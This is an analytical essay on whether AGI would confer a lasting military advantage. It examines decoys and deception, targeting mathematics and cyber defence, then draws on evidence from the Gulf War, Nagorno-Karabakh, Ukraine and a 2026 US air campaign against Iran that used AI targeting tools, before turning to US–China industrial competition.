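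The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* uses the phrase "find and fool" for the two most useful things AI could do in battle in the near future. Software can pick targets out of a cluttered background better and much faster than people can, but an enemy can trick it.

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, thought deception was gaining the advantage. American planners had hoped for decades that technology would show them everything on the battlefield, but the two RAND researchers argued that AI might make it harder to see. In the full article, published by War on the Rocks, they proposed automated deception planners, which they called "fog of war machines". Geist developed the idea in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) and also co-wrote the four-competitions study.

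A fog-of-war machine would manage deception much as Maven manages targeting. It would track satellites and move troops when none was overhead. It would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys and generate false radio traffic. It would let the enemy see a real unit when that made the overall picture more confusing. Insight Turkey's review of the book adds AI-generated deepfakes, false radar signals, and enough information to overwhelm the people reading it.

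Armies have used deception before, but unevenly. Before D-Day the Allies created phantom armies, and in 1943 British intelligence planted false invasion plans on a corpse for the Germans to find. According to RAND, successes like these often depended on talented amateurs. Software could calculate how to confuse the enemy as much as possible with the available decoys, radios and vehicles, and repeat the calculation all day.

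Missile launchers are hard to find even without decoys. Suppose a region contains 100,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. Software that detects every launcher but wrongly flags one in a thousand other vehicles will flag 50 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. Even with that low error rate, two-thirds of its alarms are false. Geist and Blumenthal expected real data to be worse. They imagined AI systems taking in everything from satellite radar to selfies on social media, most of it irrelevant, noisy or deliberately misleading.

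Geist also argues mathematically that no computer, however intelligent, could be sure of sorting this out. The finder has to decide which detections from different sensors come from the same object. With two sensors this is the same kind of problem as assigning weapons to targets, and just as easy. If three sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion combinations. With twenty objects there are about 6 × 10³⁶, and faster processors barely help. More importantly, matching three or more sets of detections is in general NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

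But NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also NP-hard, yet researchers have found the provably shortest route through a set of more than 80,000 points, and delivery companies manage with routes that are close to the shortest. A finder also needs only a good answer, since a commander can still destroy nine tanks in ten if the software mistakes one tank for two. The argument is much stronger for tasks that allow almost no mistakes, such as finding all of an enemy's nuclear missiles, and Geist developed it with nuclear war in mind.

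Geist could reply that a fog-of-war machine would deliberately put its decoys where they caused the most trouble, whereas nobody arranges cities to make a delivery company's routes hard to plan. But this would work reliably only if the hiding side knew which sensors the finder had and how the finder's software combined their data. A country with much better AI would probably be better at keeping such secrets and at discovering the other side's. So although computational hardness means that a finder can't guarantee success against every possible arrangement of decoys, an ordinary army might still be unable to come up with the arrangements that would defeat an AGI.

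A lack of information is a more serious obstacle than a lack of computing power. In the earlier example, three independent clues made it about 93 percent likely that a vehicle was a launcher. Suppose there are 100 vehicles, ten of them launchers, and the enemy adds ten decoys that produce all three clues as reliably as the launchers do. The probability falls to about 48 percent. More clues of the same kind could never raise it above 50 percent, because the data don't distinguish launchers from decoys, and even a superintelligence with the same data would have to guess which was which.

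The finder could look for different data instead. An inflatable launcher may look right in a photograph but give off no engine heat and leave no deep tracks. Each new kind of sensor forces the hider to make a more elaborate and expensive decoy, and a perfect decoy would have to be another launcher. The finder could also shoot at both without trying to tell them apart. That would take twice as many missiles, which benefits the hider if a decoy costs less than the missile that destroys it.

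In the ten-ship example, Fleet B scouted poorly and lost all ten of its ships, but decoys could have saved them. If B had ten decoys that A couldn't distinguish from real ships, A would still fire 40 missiles, but 20 of them would go to the decoys. B's ships can stop 30, so they would stop the other 20, and B would lose no ships.

Four decoys would be enough for B, because about 29 missiles would then head for real ships, which is fewer than B can stop. If B puts out ten, A has to identify at least seven of them as decoys before it can disable any ships. A's advantage in scouting therefore doesn't help unless A can also tell decoys from real ships.

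The decoys don't help B's own attack, which still fails, so neither side loses a ship. A draw is enough if B only has to keep A away from its coast, but not if it has to break a blockade. A might also learn from the first salvo which targets were false, because a decoy that is hit may not burn or sink like a ship. B would then need new decoys before the second salvo.

### Command and computer networks

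The RAND paper predicts that mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, will survive the adoption of AI. It predicts neither a single AI planner that directs everything nor swarms that make all their own decisions. Greater intelligence doesn't give a headquarters or a local unit the information that only the other has. A headquarters doesn't know that a bridge has collapsed until somebody nearby reports it, and the unit at the bridge may not know that reinforcements are an hour away.

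A weaker side's units can go on fighting for some time after an attack on communications cuts them off from headquarters, if they know the objective and have permission to improvise. But an army that routed every decision through one superior AI would lose its main advantage if an enemy cut its links to that AI.

The cyber findings are also fairly hopeful for defenders. At present an attacker needs only one usable flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect everything. The RAND paper suggests that AI could help defenders by writing software that has fewer flaws when it goes into service.

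A defender that removed nine-tenths of its flaws would be much safer, but a determined attacker that can try many systems would still get into some of them. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding each flaw in a system. If the system has 100 flaws, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If it has ten, the chance is still about 40 percent, and it falls to 5 percent only when a single flaw is left.

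Defensive AI also gives attackers a new target. By taking over the program that monitors a network for intruders, an enemy might gain access to the whole network. Whoever has the AI to write better code also benefits from it first. A country with a lead could repair its own software while searching for flaws in a rival's older software, and military equipment often stays in service for decades.

Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, adds that cyberattacks make complicated operations less predictable. When something fails, a commander may not know whether it malfunctioned or the enemy sabotaged it. Commanders who suspect that an enemy is inside their systems also can't be confident that a large operation will work. Fearon thinks that if both sides have this worry, it could be a mild force for peace, because starting a war would be riskier.

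### Attack and defence

Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defender on land once more than one country has it. He expects it to make weapons more accurate and targets easier to find, which would hurt attackers more because they have to cross open ground while defenders can wait under cover. Attackers also use fire to keep the defenders' heads down as they advance, but Fearon sees no reason why better sensors would improve this fire more than the defenders' fire at the advancing troops. He thinks drones have already shifted the balance towards defence, and suggests that AGI could also produce more sophisticated mines that defenders control remotely.

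Suppose 100 vehicles need an hour to cross the ground in front of a defended position, and the defenders can find and hit one every two minutes. The attackers lose 30 vehicles. If AI doubles that rate, they lose 60, and the attack probably fails. The same AI would help the attackers find the defenders, but a soldier in a cellar with the radio off is much harder to find than a column of vehicles on a road. The attackers would do better to destroy the defenders' drones and launchers first, and the defence would then depend on whether those weapons could survive.

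American bases and forces in the western Pacific are vulnerable to Chinese missiles, so China would have a strong incentive to attack them at the start of a war over Taiwan. In an April 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Andrew Lim and Fearon proposed applying the principles that protect nuclear forces to conventional long-range missiles, spreading them among submarines, bombers and road-mobile launchers. If enough American missiles survived to wreck an invasion, China would gain much less by firing first. This would be deterrence by denial, since the surviving missiles would threaten the invasion fleet rather than Chinese cities.

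After an hour's drive, the launcher in the earlier tracking example could be anywhere in about 2,800 square kilometres. If each warhead destroyed everything within 100 metres, covering that area would take about 90,000 warheads. Even if the launcher had to stay on 500 kilometres of road, it would take 2,500. But if a drone follows the launcher for the whole hour, one warhead may be enough. The proposal therefore depends on escaping the enemy's sensors, and good AI would make that harder.

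Fearon's argument about randomness implies that the launcher's crew can make its movements harder to predict. Software might learn a crew's habits and predict where it will go next, but if the crew chooses its route by rolling dice, no software, however intelligent, can predict the route without information that only the crew has. A sensor may still see the launcher once it moves. Fearon grants that AGI could make these conventional forces harder to protect, and that their owner might need time to adapt or to start using AGI itself.

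An attacker can use randomness too. If a general picks one of four landing beaches by tossing coins, the defender's AI cannot predict the choice before the order goes out, so the defender has to guard all four or wait and react. Surprise is especially valuable when forces are as fragile as the fleets in the salvo model. Fearon gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

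Surprise can also give the defender's advantage to the attacker. If an attacker seizes a strip of land or an island before the victim can respond, the victim has to cross the ground or the water to take it back. The attacker's drones, mines and missiles then have all the benefits that Fearon attributes to defence. A technology that makes it hard to take territory could encourage a government to seize a small piece quickly and dare its neighbour to recover it.

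A cyberattack could also get around a strong defence by stopping orders to fire from reaching its concealed launchers and remote-controlled mines. Fearon accepts that AGI could greatly strengthen conventional attacks, at least for a while, if it let one side clear every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's command system. He doesn't know whether this is realistic, or whether anyone could prepare it without the victim noticing. He recommends investing now in redundant communications and secure control systems. A defender could also tell its units in advance what to do if they lose contact, as mission command allows.

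Relying on deception or numbers would be riskier for the weaker side if only its rival had AGI. The RAND study by Burdette and others assumes that the two sides are peers, so it can't show that either approach would work against a country with a monopoly. That country could use AGI to see through its rival's decoys and design better ones for itself, and its drones might be so much better that the rival could never build enough to compensate. Fearon expects defence to be favoured, but he too is describing a world in which several states have AGI.

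However, the weaker side's best measures are fairly simple. Decoys, mines, mobile launchers and spare radios do not require the most advanced AI, and a country can begin buying them before its rival's AGI exists. The leader needs time to engineer and produce its new weapons and train people to use them. Fearon thinks AGI's biggest military effect may come from making one country's arms industry far more efficient than any other's, which would mean solving political and organisational problems that AI can't solve by itself. A rival that used the delay to disperse its missiles and build decoys might be harder to beat when the new weapons were ready than when they were designed.

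## What do recent wars show about technological leads?

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead wins wars is the Gulf War, but analysts still disagree about how much technology contributed to that victory. Since then, several countries have fought with large numbers of drones, and the United States has used AI to help choose its targets. The results have been much less consistent than in 1991.

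### The Gulf War

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition sent 795,000 troops to drive an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand out of Kuwait. After almost six weeks of bombing, two army corps went around the western end of the Iraqi line while the US Marines broke through it near the coast. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) counts 240 coalition dead, fewer than one soldier in 3,000. (Aschenbrenner's figure is 292 dead.) Biddle's loss rate is less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, itself a famous rout. Even the best published forecast of casualties was about three times too high, and some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high.

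About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, which is evidence against the usual explanation that the coalition's aircraft, sensors and guided weapons destroyed the Iraqi army, or its will to fight, before the ground troops arrived. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, lost less than a quarter of its tanks to air attack, and many of its crews fought when the Americans reached them. Biddle estimates that at least 600 Iraqi tanks resisted, more than the entire German army had in Normandy in July 1944 (fewer than 500).

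Better American tanks don't explain the result by themselves either. The US Army's M1A1 had thermal sights, which show warm objects through darkness and dust, and a gun that could destroy a tank 3,000 metres away. Most of the Marines' tanks were M60s, a 1960s model with neither, yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did. And in hundreds of earlier mock battles in the Mojave Desert, American units in M1A1s had almost always lost to a resident training force with simulated T-72s, the Soviet tank that the Republican Guard used.

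Biddle's own explanation is that the new technology let skilled troops punish mistakes much more severely than before, and the Iraqis made many. His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting, where three companies of American cavalry ran into a Republican Guard brigade during a sandstorm. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle. They had parked their tanks behind heaps of loose sand, which didn't stop shells and which the Americans could see from thousands of metres away. Their forward observers sent no warning. When the shooting began, some crews mistook it for another air raid and ran from their tanks to the shelters.

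The US military and the Institute for Defense Analyses had reconstructed the battle minute by minute on a computer, so researchers could change one thing and rerun it.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning only | 5 |
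| As in the real battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

If the Iraqis had not made the two mistakes, the Americans would have lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses would have fallen from 86 to about 30. Digging in helps so much because a thermal sight can't see a tank below ground level. The crew drives up to shoot only when the Americans are close enough to see, and at that range better sights make much less difference. The Americans' skill mattered too. In another run, the Iraqis made both mistakes and the Americans had all their technology but advanced in a straggling column, as a poorly trained unit might, and lost more than 25 vehicles.

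Biddle argues that technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between armies of equal skill. If he is right, a country with a 20- or 30-year lead would rout badly trained armies but suffer heavy losses against one that digs in, hides and posts sentries who report what they see. If technology won the Gulf War by itself, the same lead should be enough to rout anyone. On Biddle's view, an AI lead over China or Russia would be worth much less than the casualty figures from Kuwait suggest, unless their armies turned out to be as careless as Iraq's.

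The simulation is less reassuring for skilled armies than Biddle's conclusion. Against the full American technology, correcting one mistake barely helped the Iraqis unless they corrected the other too. Without the Americans' thermal sights, correcting one mistake was enough to raise American losses from 16 vehicles to 39. So the better the attacker's technology, the fewer mistakes a defender can safely make. An AGI that watched every vehicle and radio in a region might notice mistakes that no human enemy would have seen, so even the most skilled human armies might not be skilled enough.

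Technology can also cause mistakes. Iraqi crews ran to the shelters because weeks of bombing had taught them to.

However, the Iraqi errors were basic. An ordinary language model could tell a commander to dig the tanks in and to treat a silent observation post as a warning, but getting tired conscripts to dig would be harder. All of this rests on one simulated battle in open desert, so the pattern in the table is more reliable than the exact numbers.

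The coalition achieved its goal because defeating the Iraqi army was enough to free Kuwait, but it left Saddam Hussein in power. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove him, it won the conventional war in weeks and then spent years fighting insurgents, who offered few targets for that kind of technology.

### Nagorno-Karabakh

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region within Azerbaijan's borders that Armenians had controlled since the 1990s. Both sides had mostly Soviet-designed weapons. But Azerbaijan had also bought Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, which can watch an area for hours and fire small guided missiles, and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. The Armenians had nothing comparable and few air defences that worked against these weapons.

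Amos Fox (2024), a retired US Army officer, argues in *Obstructive Warfare* that many commentators read too much into Azerbaijan's videos of its drones destroying tanks and artillery when they announced that war had changed for good. The videos showed individual strikes but not why they worked. Fox thinks they worked partly because of the terrain, Armenia's unsuitable air defences and its poor tactics. Armenian units bunched together and moved along predictable routes, and he compares them with the Iraqi columns that American aircraft caught on the road out of Kuwait in 1991. He thinks strikes from a distance work well against such targets and much less well against others, which is close to Biddle's view of the Gulf War.

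The casualties were also far less one-sided than they looked in the videos. By the two governments' own counts, about 2,900 Azerbaijani and 3,800 Armenian soldiers died. Azerbaijan's infantry still had to take the mountains on foot. Their capture of Shusha, a hill town above the region's main city and the road to Armenia, decided the war, and within days Armenia accepted a ceasefire that Russia had arranged. Azerbaijan also had about three times Armenia's population, much more money and open support from Turkey, so it might have won without the drones, though probably more slowly and with more dead.

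Azerbaijan recovered most of the land it had lost in the 1990s. Russian peacekeepers moved into the rest, but in September 2023 Azerbaijan took that too in a single day. As in Kuwait, the winner wanted territory, which an army can occupy once it has beaten its opponent.

### Ukraine

The first weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 looked similar, except that the defender could see more of the battlefield. Russian armoured columns advanced along a few roads, and the Ukrainians spotted them, passed on their positions and destroyed many of them with armed drones and other weapons. The Russians then adapted, and their jamming and air defences made large drones like the TB2 almost useless near the front. Both armies turned to small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. These are cheap and accurate but have a much shorter range. Fox describes them as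 weapons for close fighting rather than for destroying an army from far away.

In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said that drones were causing about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. This is a wartime estimate from one of the combatants, but there is little doubt that drones took over much of the killing from artillery after the first years of the war. Soldiers also use drones to watch the ground on both sides of the front so closely that a vehicle moving there in daylight is unlikely to survive long.

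AI has played a smaller part in this than the drones themselves. Scharre observed in 2024 that the technology at the front was several years behind the state of the art, even though the kind of image-recognition software a drone needs to find targets was already more than ten years old. A Ukrainian company claimed that its fully autonomous weapon had been used in combat, but nobody had confirmed this independently. Both armies also found a way around jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. These drones have no radio link to jam, but the fibre limits their range and can snag on trees.

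None of this has restored much movement to the front. Russia held a little under a fifth of Ukraine at the end of 2022 and about a fifth at the end of 2025. In 2022 Ukraine's American-supplied HIMARS rockets damaged the bridges that supplied Russian troops in the city of Kherson, which helped force them back across the Dnipro river. Given that success, Fox seems to go too far in considering HIMARS and the American-supplied ATACMS missiles good at killing exposed troops who stay in one place, but of little use in changing the results of battles. Still, Ukraine has not been able to repeat the success on the same scale, partly because Russia moved its depots and headquarters further from the front.

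Fox expects AI to make the problem worse. If better sensors make movement more dangerous, armies will stay in trenches and cities, and wars will last longer and use more ammunition. Fearon also expects AI to favour defenders on land. The stalemate might show that they are right and surveillance favours defenders, or only that two armies with equally good surveillance cancel each other out.

The war in Ukraine isn't enough to settle this, because both armies have had good surveillance for most of it. Cases in which one side could see better are weak evidence that surveillance helps whichever side has the advantage. In 1991 and 2020 the attacker could see much better than the defender and won. In early 2022 the defender could see better, and the attack on Kyiv failed. The later stalemate in Ukraine fits Fearon's argument, which is about wars in which both sides have the technology.

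Surveillance contributed to the stalemate, but so did the huge minefields both armies laid and their air defences, which kept most enemy aircraft away from the front. Attackers could still move quickly when they found a weak place. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through a thinly held part of the Russian line near Kharkiv and recovered thousands of square kilometres in a few days. In August 2024, when drones were far more common, it surprised Russia again by crossing the border into the Kursk region. An army that knows where its enemy is may still misjudge what the enemy intends, or have too few troops nearby to respond.

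To avoid the situation that Russia and Ukraine are in, a country with much better AI would have to blind its enemy by shooting down its drones, jamming its radio links and fooling its software. If the country only saw the enemy more clearly, its own troops would still be visible whenever they moved. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has managed to blind the other for long, but neither has had a large technological lead.

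### The air campaigns against Iran

Israel attacked Iran for 12 days in June 2025, and American bombers struck Iran's underground nuclear sites. Iran could do little to keep Israeli aircraft out of its airspace. Yet the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and one American aim was still to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

The second war is by far the best evidence about AI-aided targeting. More than 50,000 American personnel took part, according to JNS (2026). An early version of the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the American command in the Middle East, lists about 6,000 targets struck in the first 13 days. The U.S. Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 by the ceasefire on 8 April, after 38 days. The daily rate therefore fell from about 460 targets in the first 13 days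 to about 280 afterwards. About 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", meaning that they appeared only when the aircraft were already in the air. A faster kill chain should be most useful against these, because a crew has to find, identify and strike them during one flight.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the American command, confirmed in March that his forces were using several advanced AI tools. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report based on unnamed sources. As planners prepared for the war, the Maven targeting system and Anthropic's model Claude together proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system later helped assess the strikes. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but the military kept using Claude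 because it had no replacement ready.

It is much harder to say how much difference the AI made. The Pentagon and Palantir wouldn't comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 13,000 targets the Americans would have hit without Maven. They had also been studying Iran for decades and had enough aircraft and missiles nearby for a very large first attack.

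On the day of the ceasefire, the Pentagon claimed an overwhelming victory. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defence systems, sunk more than 90 percent of its regular fleet and, with their partners, attacked about 90 percent of its weapons factories. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, called Iran's missile programme "functionally destroyed". IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* (2026) reports that the Pentagon counted 13 American dead. That is about one in 3,850 of the personnel involved, slightly lower than the coalition's death rate in the 1991 Gulf War, though the Americans did not send an army into Iran.

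American intelligence agencies soon reached a different conclusion about the missiles. The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to classified assessments from early May, Iran still had about 70 percent of both its mobile launchers and its pre-war missiles. It had regained access to roughly 90 percent of its underground missile facilities and to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel through which Gulf oil reaches the ocean. The White House rejected this and said that Iran's military had been "crushed". But in November, Lior Ben Ari reported for the Israeli site ynet, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that American estimates of the stockpile were 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, still at least half of what Iran had before the war.

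If both the official claims and the leaked assessments are roughly right, the campaign was far better at destroying ships, factories and air defences than at destroying missile launchers. The earlier arguments about hiding would predict this. A factory can't move, a warship is hard to conceal, and an air defence radar reveals its position when switched on, while the launchers could drive away or stay underground.

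A shortage of bunker-busting bombs, which better targeting software wouldn't have fixed, may have been a bigger obstacle than finding the underground bases. i24NEWS's *US intelligence assesses Iran retains 70% of prewar missile stockpile* relays the *New York Times*'s explanation that American planners had few of these bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China or North Korea. So they often tried to seal the entrances instead of destroying what was inside, with mixed results, and the Iranians later got back into most of the bases.

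### What the strikes on Iran achieved

The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him and the government survived. At the ceasefire Iran agreed to negotiate and to let ships through the Strait of Hormuz for two weeks. By August two rounds of diplomacy had produced only pauses in the fighting, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that month that Iran's nuclear programme remained unresolved and that the United States was turning from bombing to economic pressure.

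Admiral Cooper also told Washington in July that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to an *Axios* report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iran was still attacking ships in early December. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that at least 19 vessels were attacked in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, and that oil prices were more than 30 percent above their pre-war level. Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, while the White House said shipping lanes were open. Trump argued that he needed neither more strikes nor a deal because the American blockade, which had turned back 163 vessels, was already choking Iran's economy.

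Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that a system that cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Iran's navy and air force may have been obsolete in that sense, but Iran could still disrupt much of the Gulf's oil trade. It didn't have to sink many ships, because a shipowner may not send a tanker if there seems to be even a small chance of losing it. So even a campaign that destroyed nine in ten of the weapons threatening the Strait of Hormuz could leave traffic disrupted.

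Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". American aims in Iran also differed from those of the coalition in 1991 or Azerbaijan in 2020. The United States could sink the navy and wreck factories by itself, but reopening the strait and ending the nuclear programme required either the Iranian government's agreement or an invasion, which nobody attempted. Hitting more targets a day would help with the first kind of aim, but might do little for the second if the government is willing to put up with the damage.

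Even so, the campaign destroyed most of Iran's large ships and much of its arms industry, which would probably take years to rebuild. A government that mainly wanted to make Iran less able to fight the next war could regard that as success, especially with only 13 lives lost on its side. But the war depleted American munitions, and Trump acknowledged that it had probably contributed to his party's losses in the November elections.

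### Errors in targeting

The worst known error came on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children, while the Bulgarian site Money.bg reports more than 165 dead. The Pentagon has not published its findings. According to Money.bg's account of the preliminary investigation, an American Tomahawk missile probably hit the school because the Defense Intelligence Agency's coordinates were out of date. Satellite pictures show the building had been separate from the military site next door since about 2017.

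Press reports have also blamed ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but nobody outside the government can tell how much the software contributed. Militaries have often bombed the wrong building because of outdated data, even without AI. But AI can turn such an error into a strike faster, and a reviewer with 5,000 proposed targets a day has less time to check each one. If one in a thousand of the 13,000 targets was wrong, that would mean 13 mistaken strikes.

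Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results, because then a military can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse. Militaries could use AI to look for signs of civilians before a strike and to compare old coordinates with new pictures, but Lewis says they rarely ask for such features. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that the American military's early use of AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after AI was introduced, although that alone doesn't show that AI caused the rise.

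These errors matter for military advantage as well as for the people killed. A missile that hits a school has missed its intended target. If the same bad data leads the army to believe it hit a military target, commanders will count a remaining threat as destroyed.

### Limits of the evidence

None of these countries had AGI. The software in Ukraine's drones was years behind the best available, and Maven helped American officers run a familiar kind of air campaign. An AGI might remove some of the obstacles the Americans met in Iran, for instance by designing cheaper bunker-busting bombs or getting factories to produce more of them, but these wars contain no evidence about how quickly it could do that. They also provide no way to separate the effect of AI from the effects of air superiority, money and training, because the side with the best AI in Iran had all of those too.

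Much of the evidence also comes from the combatants. The Pentagon's account of Iran's missile forces looked doubtful within a month, but in that case intelligence officials were willing to talk to reporters. Estimates of what AI added to the campaign come mostly from people who built, bought or used the AI.

Finally, the clearest victories were over opponents without nuclear weapons. Iraq had none in 1991, nor did Armenia in 2020, and the United States was bombing Iran partly to keep it from getting any. Russia has them, and its nuclear threats affected how much help Ukraine received. Coalition commanders in 1991 had to worry about Iraqi mines, artillery and chemical weapons, but they knew that Saddam Hussein could not respond to the loss of his army by destroying Washington.

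## Who would hold the lead, and how long would it last?

The software in Ukraine's drones was years behind the best available, and AGI might also take years to reach the battlefield. A country with AGI would have to design and test weapons, build factories, fill stockpiles, train people and work out new ways to fight. A rival could use that time to catch up or attack.

### From a capable AI system to a fielded force

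Suppose a country wants a new long-range missile. Designing it takes two years, testing it takes three, and building the factory and finding suppliers takes another three. Producing enough missiles to fill the stockpile takes four more years, while the crews train, for a total of 12. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the total falls to a little over ten years. If AI also halves the time for everything else, the total falls to about five. The total would fall to a tenth only if AI sped up every step tenfold.

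AI could probably shorten design the most. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon notes that machine learning already does very well at narrow, well-defined problems like chess and protein folding, and that in some fields a solution can become a product almost at once. Finding a lighter wing or a more efficient motor is often a narrow, well-defined problem too. But other stages can take longer than design. In 1940 North American Aviation rolled out the first P-51 Mustang about 100 days after signing the contract. Mustangs didn't start escorting American bombers into Germany until December 1943, because the aircraft first needed a better engine and factories had to build large numbers of planes.

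Testing is harder to speed up. Simulations can rule out bad designs, so a programme might need fewer physical tests. But a simulation is only as accurate as its data, and engineers still have to fire real missiles in the cold, after a year in storage, and against jamming. Enemies keep their best jammers secret, so some faults will appear only in a war.

An AGI that planned a factory perfectly would still have to wait for machine tools, explosives, magnets and electricity. Training might take much less time, because robotic weapons need no pilots and a software update can reach every copy overnight. Doctrine, an army's agreed way of fighting, changes more slowly, because commanders have to try new methods in exercises and then reorganise their units.

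Fearon expects organisations to be the biggest obstacle. Suppose an AGI recommends replacing half of an air force's fighters with drones. The pilots and the towns that build the fighters stand to lose, and they know things the planners don't. The drone manufacturer knows a drone's true cost and profits by overstating it. Fearon cites theorems showing that no procedure can guarantee honest answers from everyone in all such situations, however intelligent the planner is.

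These theorems rule out a perfect procedure, but a country only has to do better than its rivals. Frightened governments can also overcome a lot of resistance. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. If AGI helped a country repeat that expansion, the country would gain far more than it would from one brilliant design, which is why Fearon thinks AGI may matter most in the arms industry.

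Software can skip most of these steps. Language models reportedly made Maven much faster without any new aircraft or missiles. Cyberweapons don't need factories either, so the first military effects of AGI would probably be cyberattacks and better targeting for existing weapons, perhaps within months. These could matter a lot in a short war, but they wouldn't replace the bunker-busting bombs that the Americans were short of in Iran.

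### The case for a much faster build-up

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whose forecast resembles Aschenbrenner's. They think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if AI keeps growing and countries don't agree to slow it down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of the respondents saw at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

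Hendrycks and colleagues describe how such a speed-up might begin. In their example, one AI system does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. However, this example is about AI research, where most experiments run on computers. Missile research and production would have to speed up as well.

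Aschenbrenner's solution is to have robots build factories and more robots. Output might then double repeatedly. If two countries began with the same amount of industry and grew at the same rate, the one that started first would have more industry at every later date. The table also assumes equal growth rates, but the leader starts a year early and the follower begins with three times as much industry.

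| Time for output to double | Leader's growth during its one-year head start | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 0.67 |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1.33 |
| 3 months | 16 times | 5.33 |

If output doubles once a year, the follower always produces more despite starting second, but if it doubles every three months, the leader ends up with more than five times the follower's output. Nobody knows which case is more realistic because no robot economy exists. Ordinary factories would have to build the first robots, and shortages of copper, magnets or electricity could interrupt the doubling at any point. If the doubling continued, weapons and sensors could become very cheap, which might even help the leader hunt for nuclear launchers.

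### The United States and China

The United States leads in AI models and the chips that run them, while China leads in manufacturing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The difference in computing power is much larger. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that Epoch identified in a survey published in 2025, and China had about 15 percent. The survey missed most of the world's AI chips, so these shares are rough. If they are right, and both countries had the same AGI, the United States could run about five copies for each one that China ran.

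A small American lead might also grow. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) mention the possibility that a country with slightly better AI could use it to develop the next system sooner. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe instead predict rough parity, and point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek produced competitive models despite American export restrictions. They also expect AI breakthroughs to become public quickly, because most developers are companies with products to sell.

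China's industrial lead is easier to see. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world total and more than eight times the American number. China also makes more cheap drones than any other country.

China's strength in manufacturing could cancel out an American lead in design. If American engineers design a new drone two years before their Chinese counterparts, and American factories make 1,000 a year, the United States will have 2,000 when China starts production. If China then makes 3,000 a year, it will catch up after one year and be ahead from then on. The American lead in numbers would last three years and peak at 2,000 drones.

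The United States has far more experience of using AI in war, most recently against Iran. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979.

China might even prefer to come second. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks its leaders could choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, then stealing or copying the results and trying to use them better. He adds that they might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company. The war with Iran may have encouraged that doubt, since the American military kept using Claude after President Trump ordered the government to stop.

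### What Chinese military researchers write

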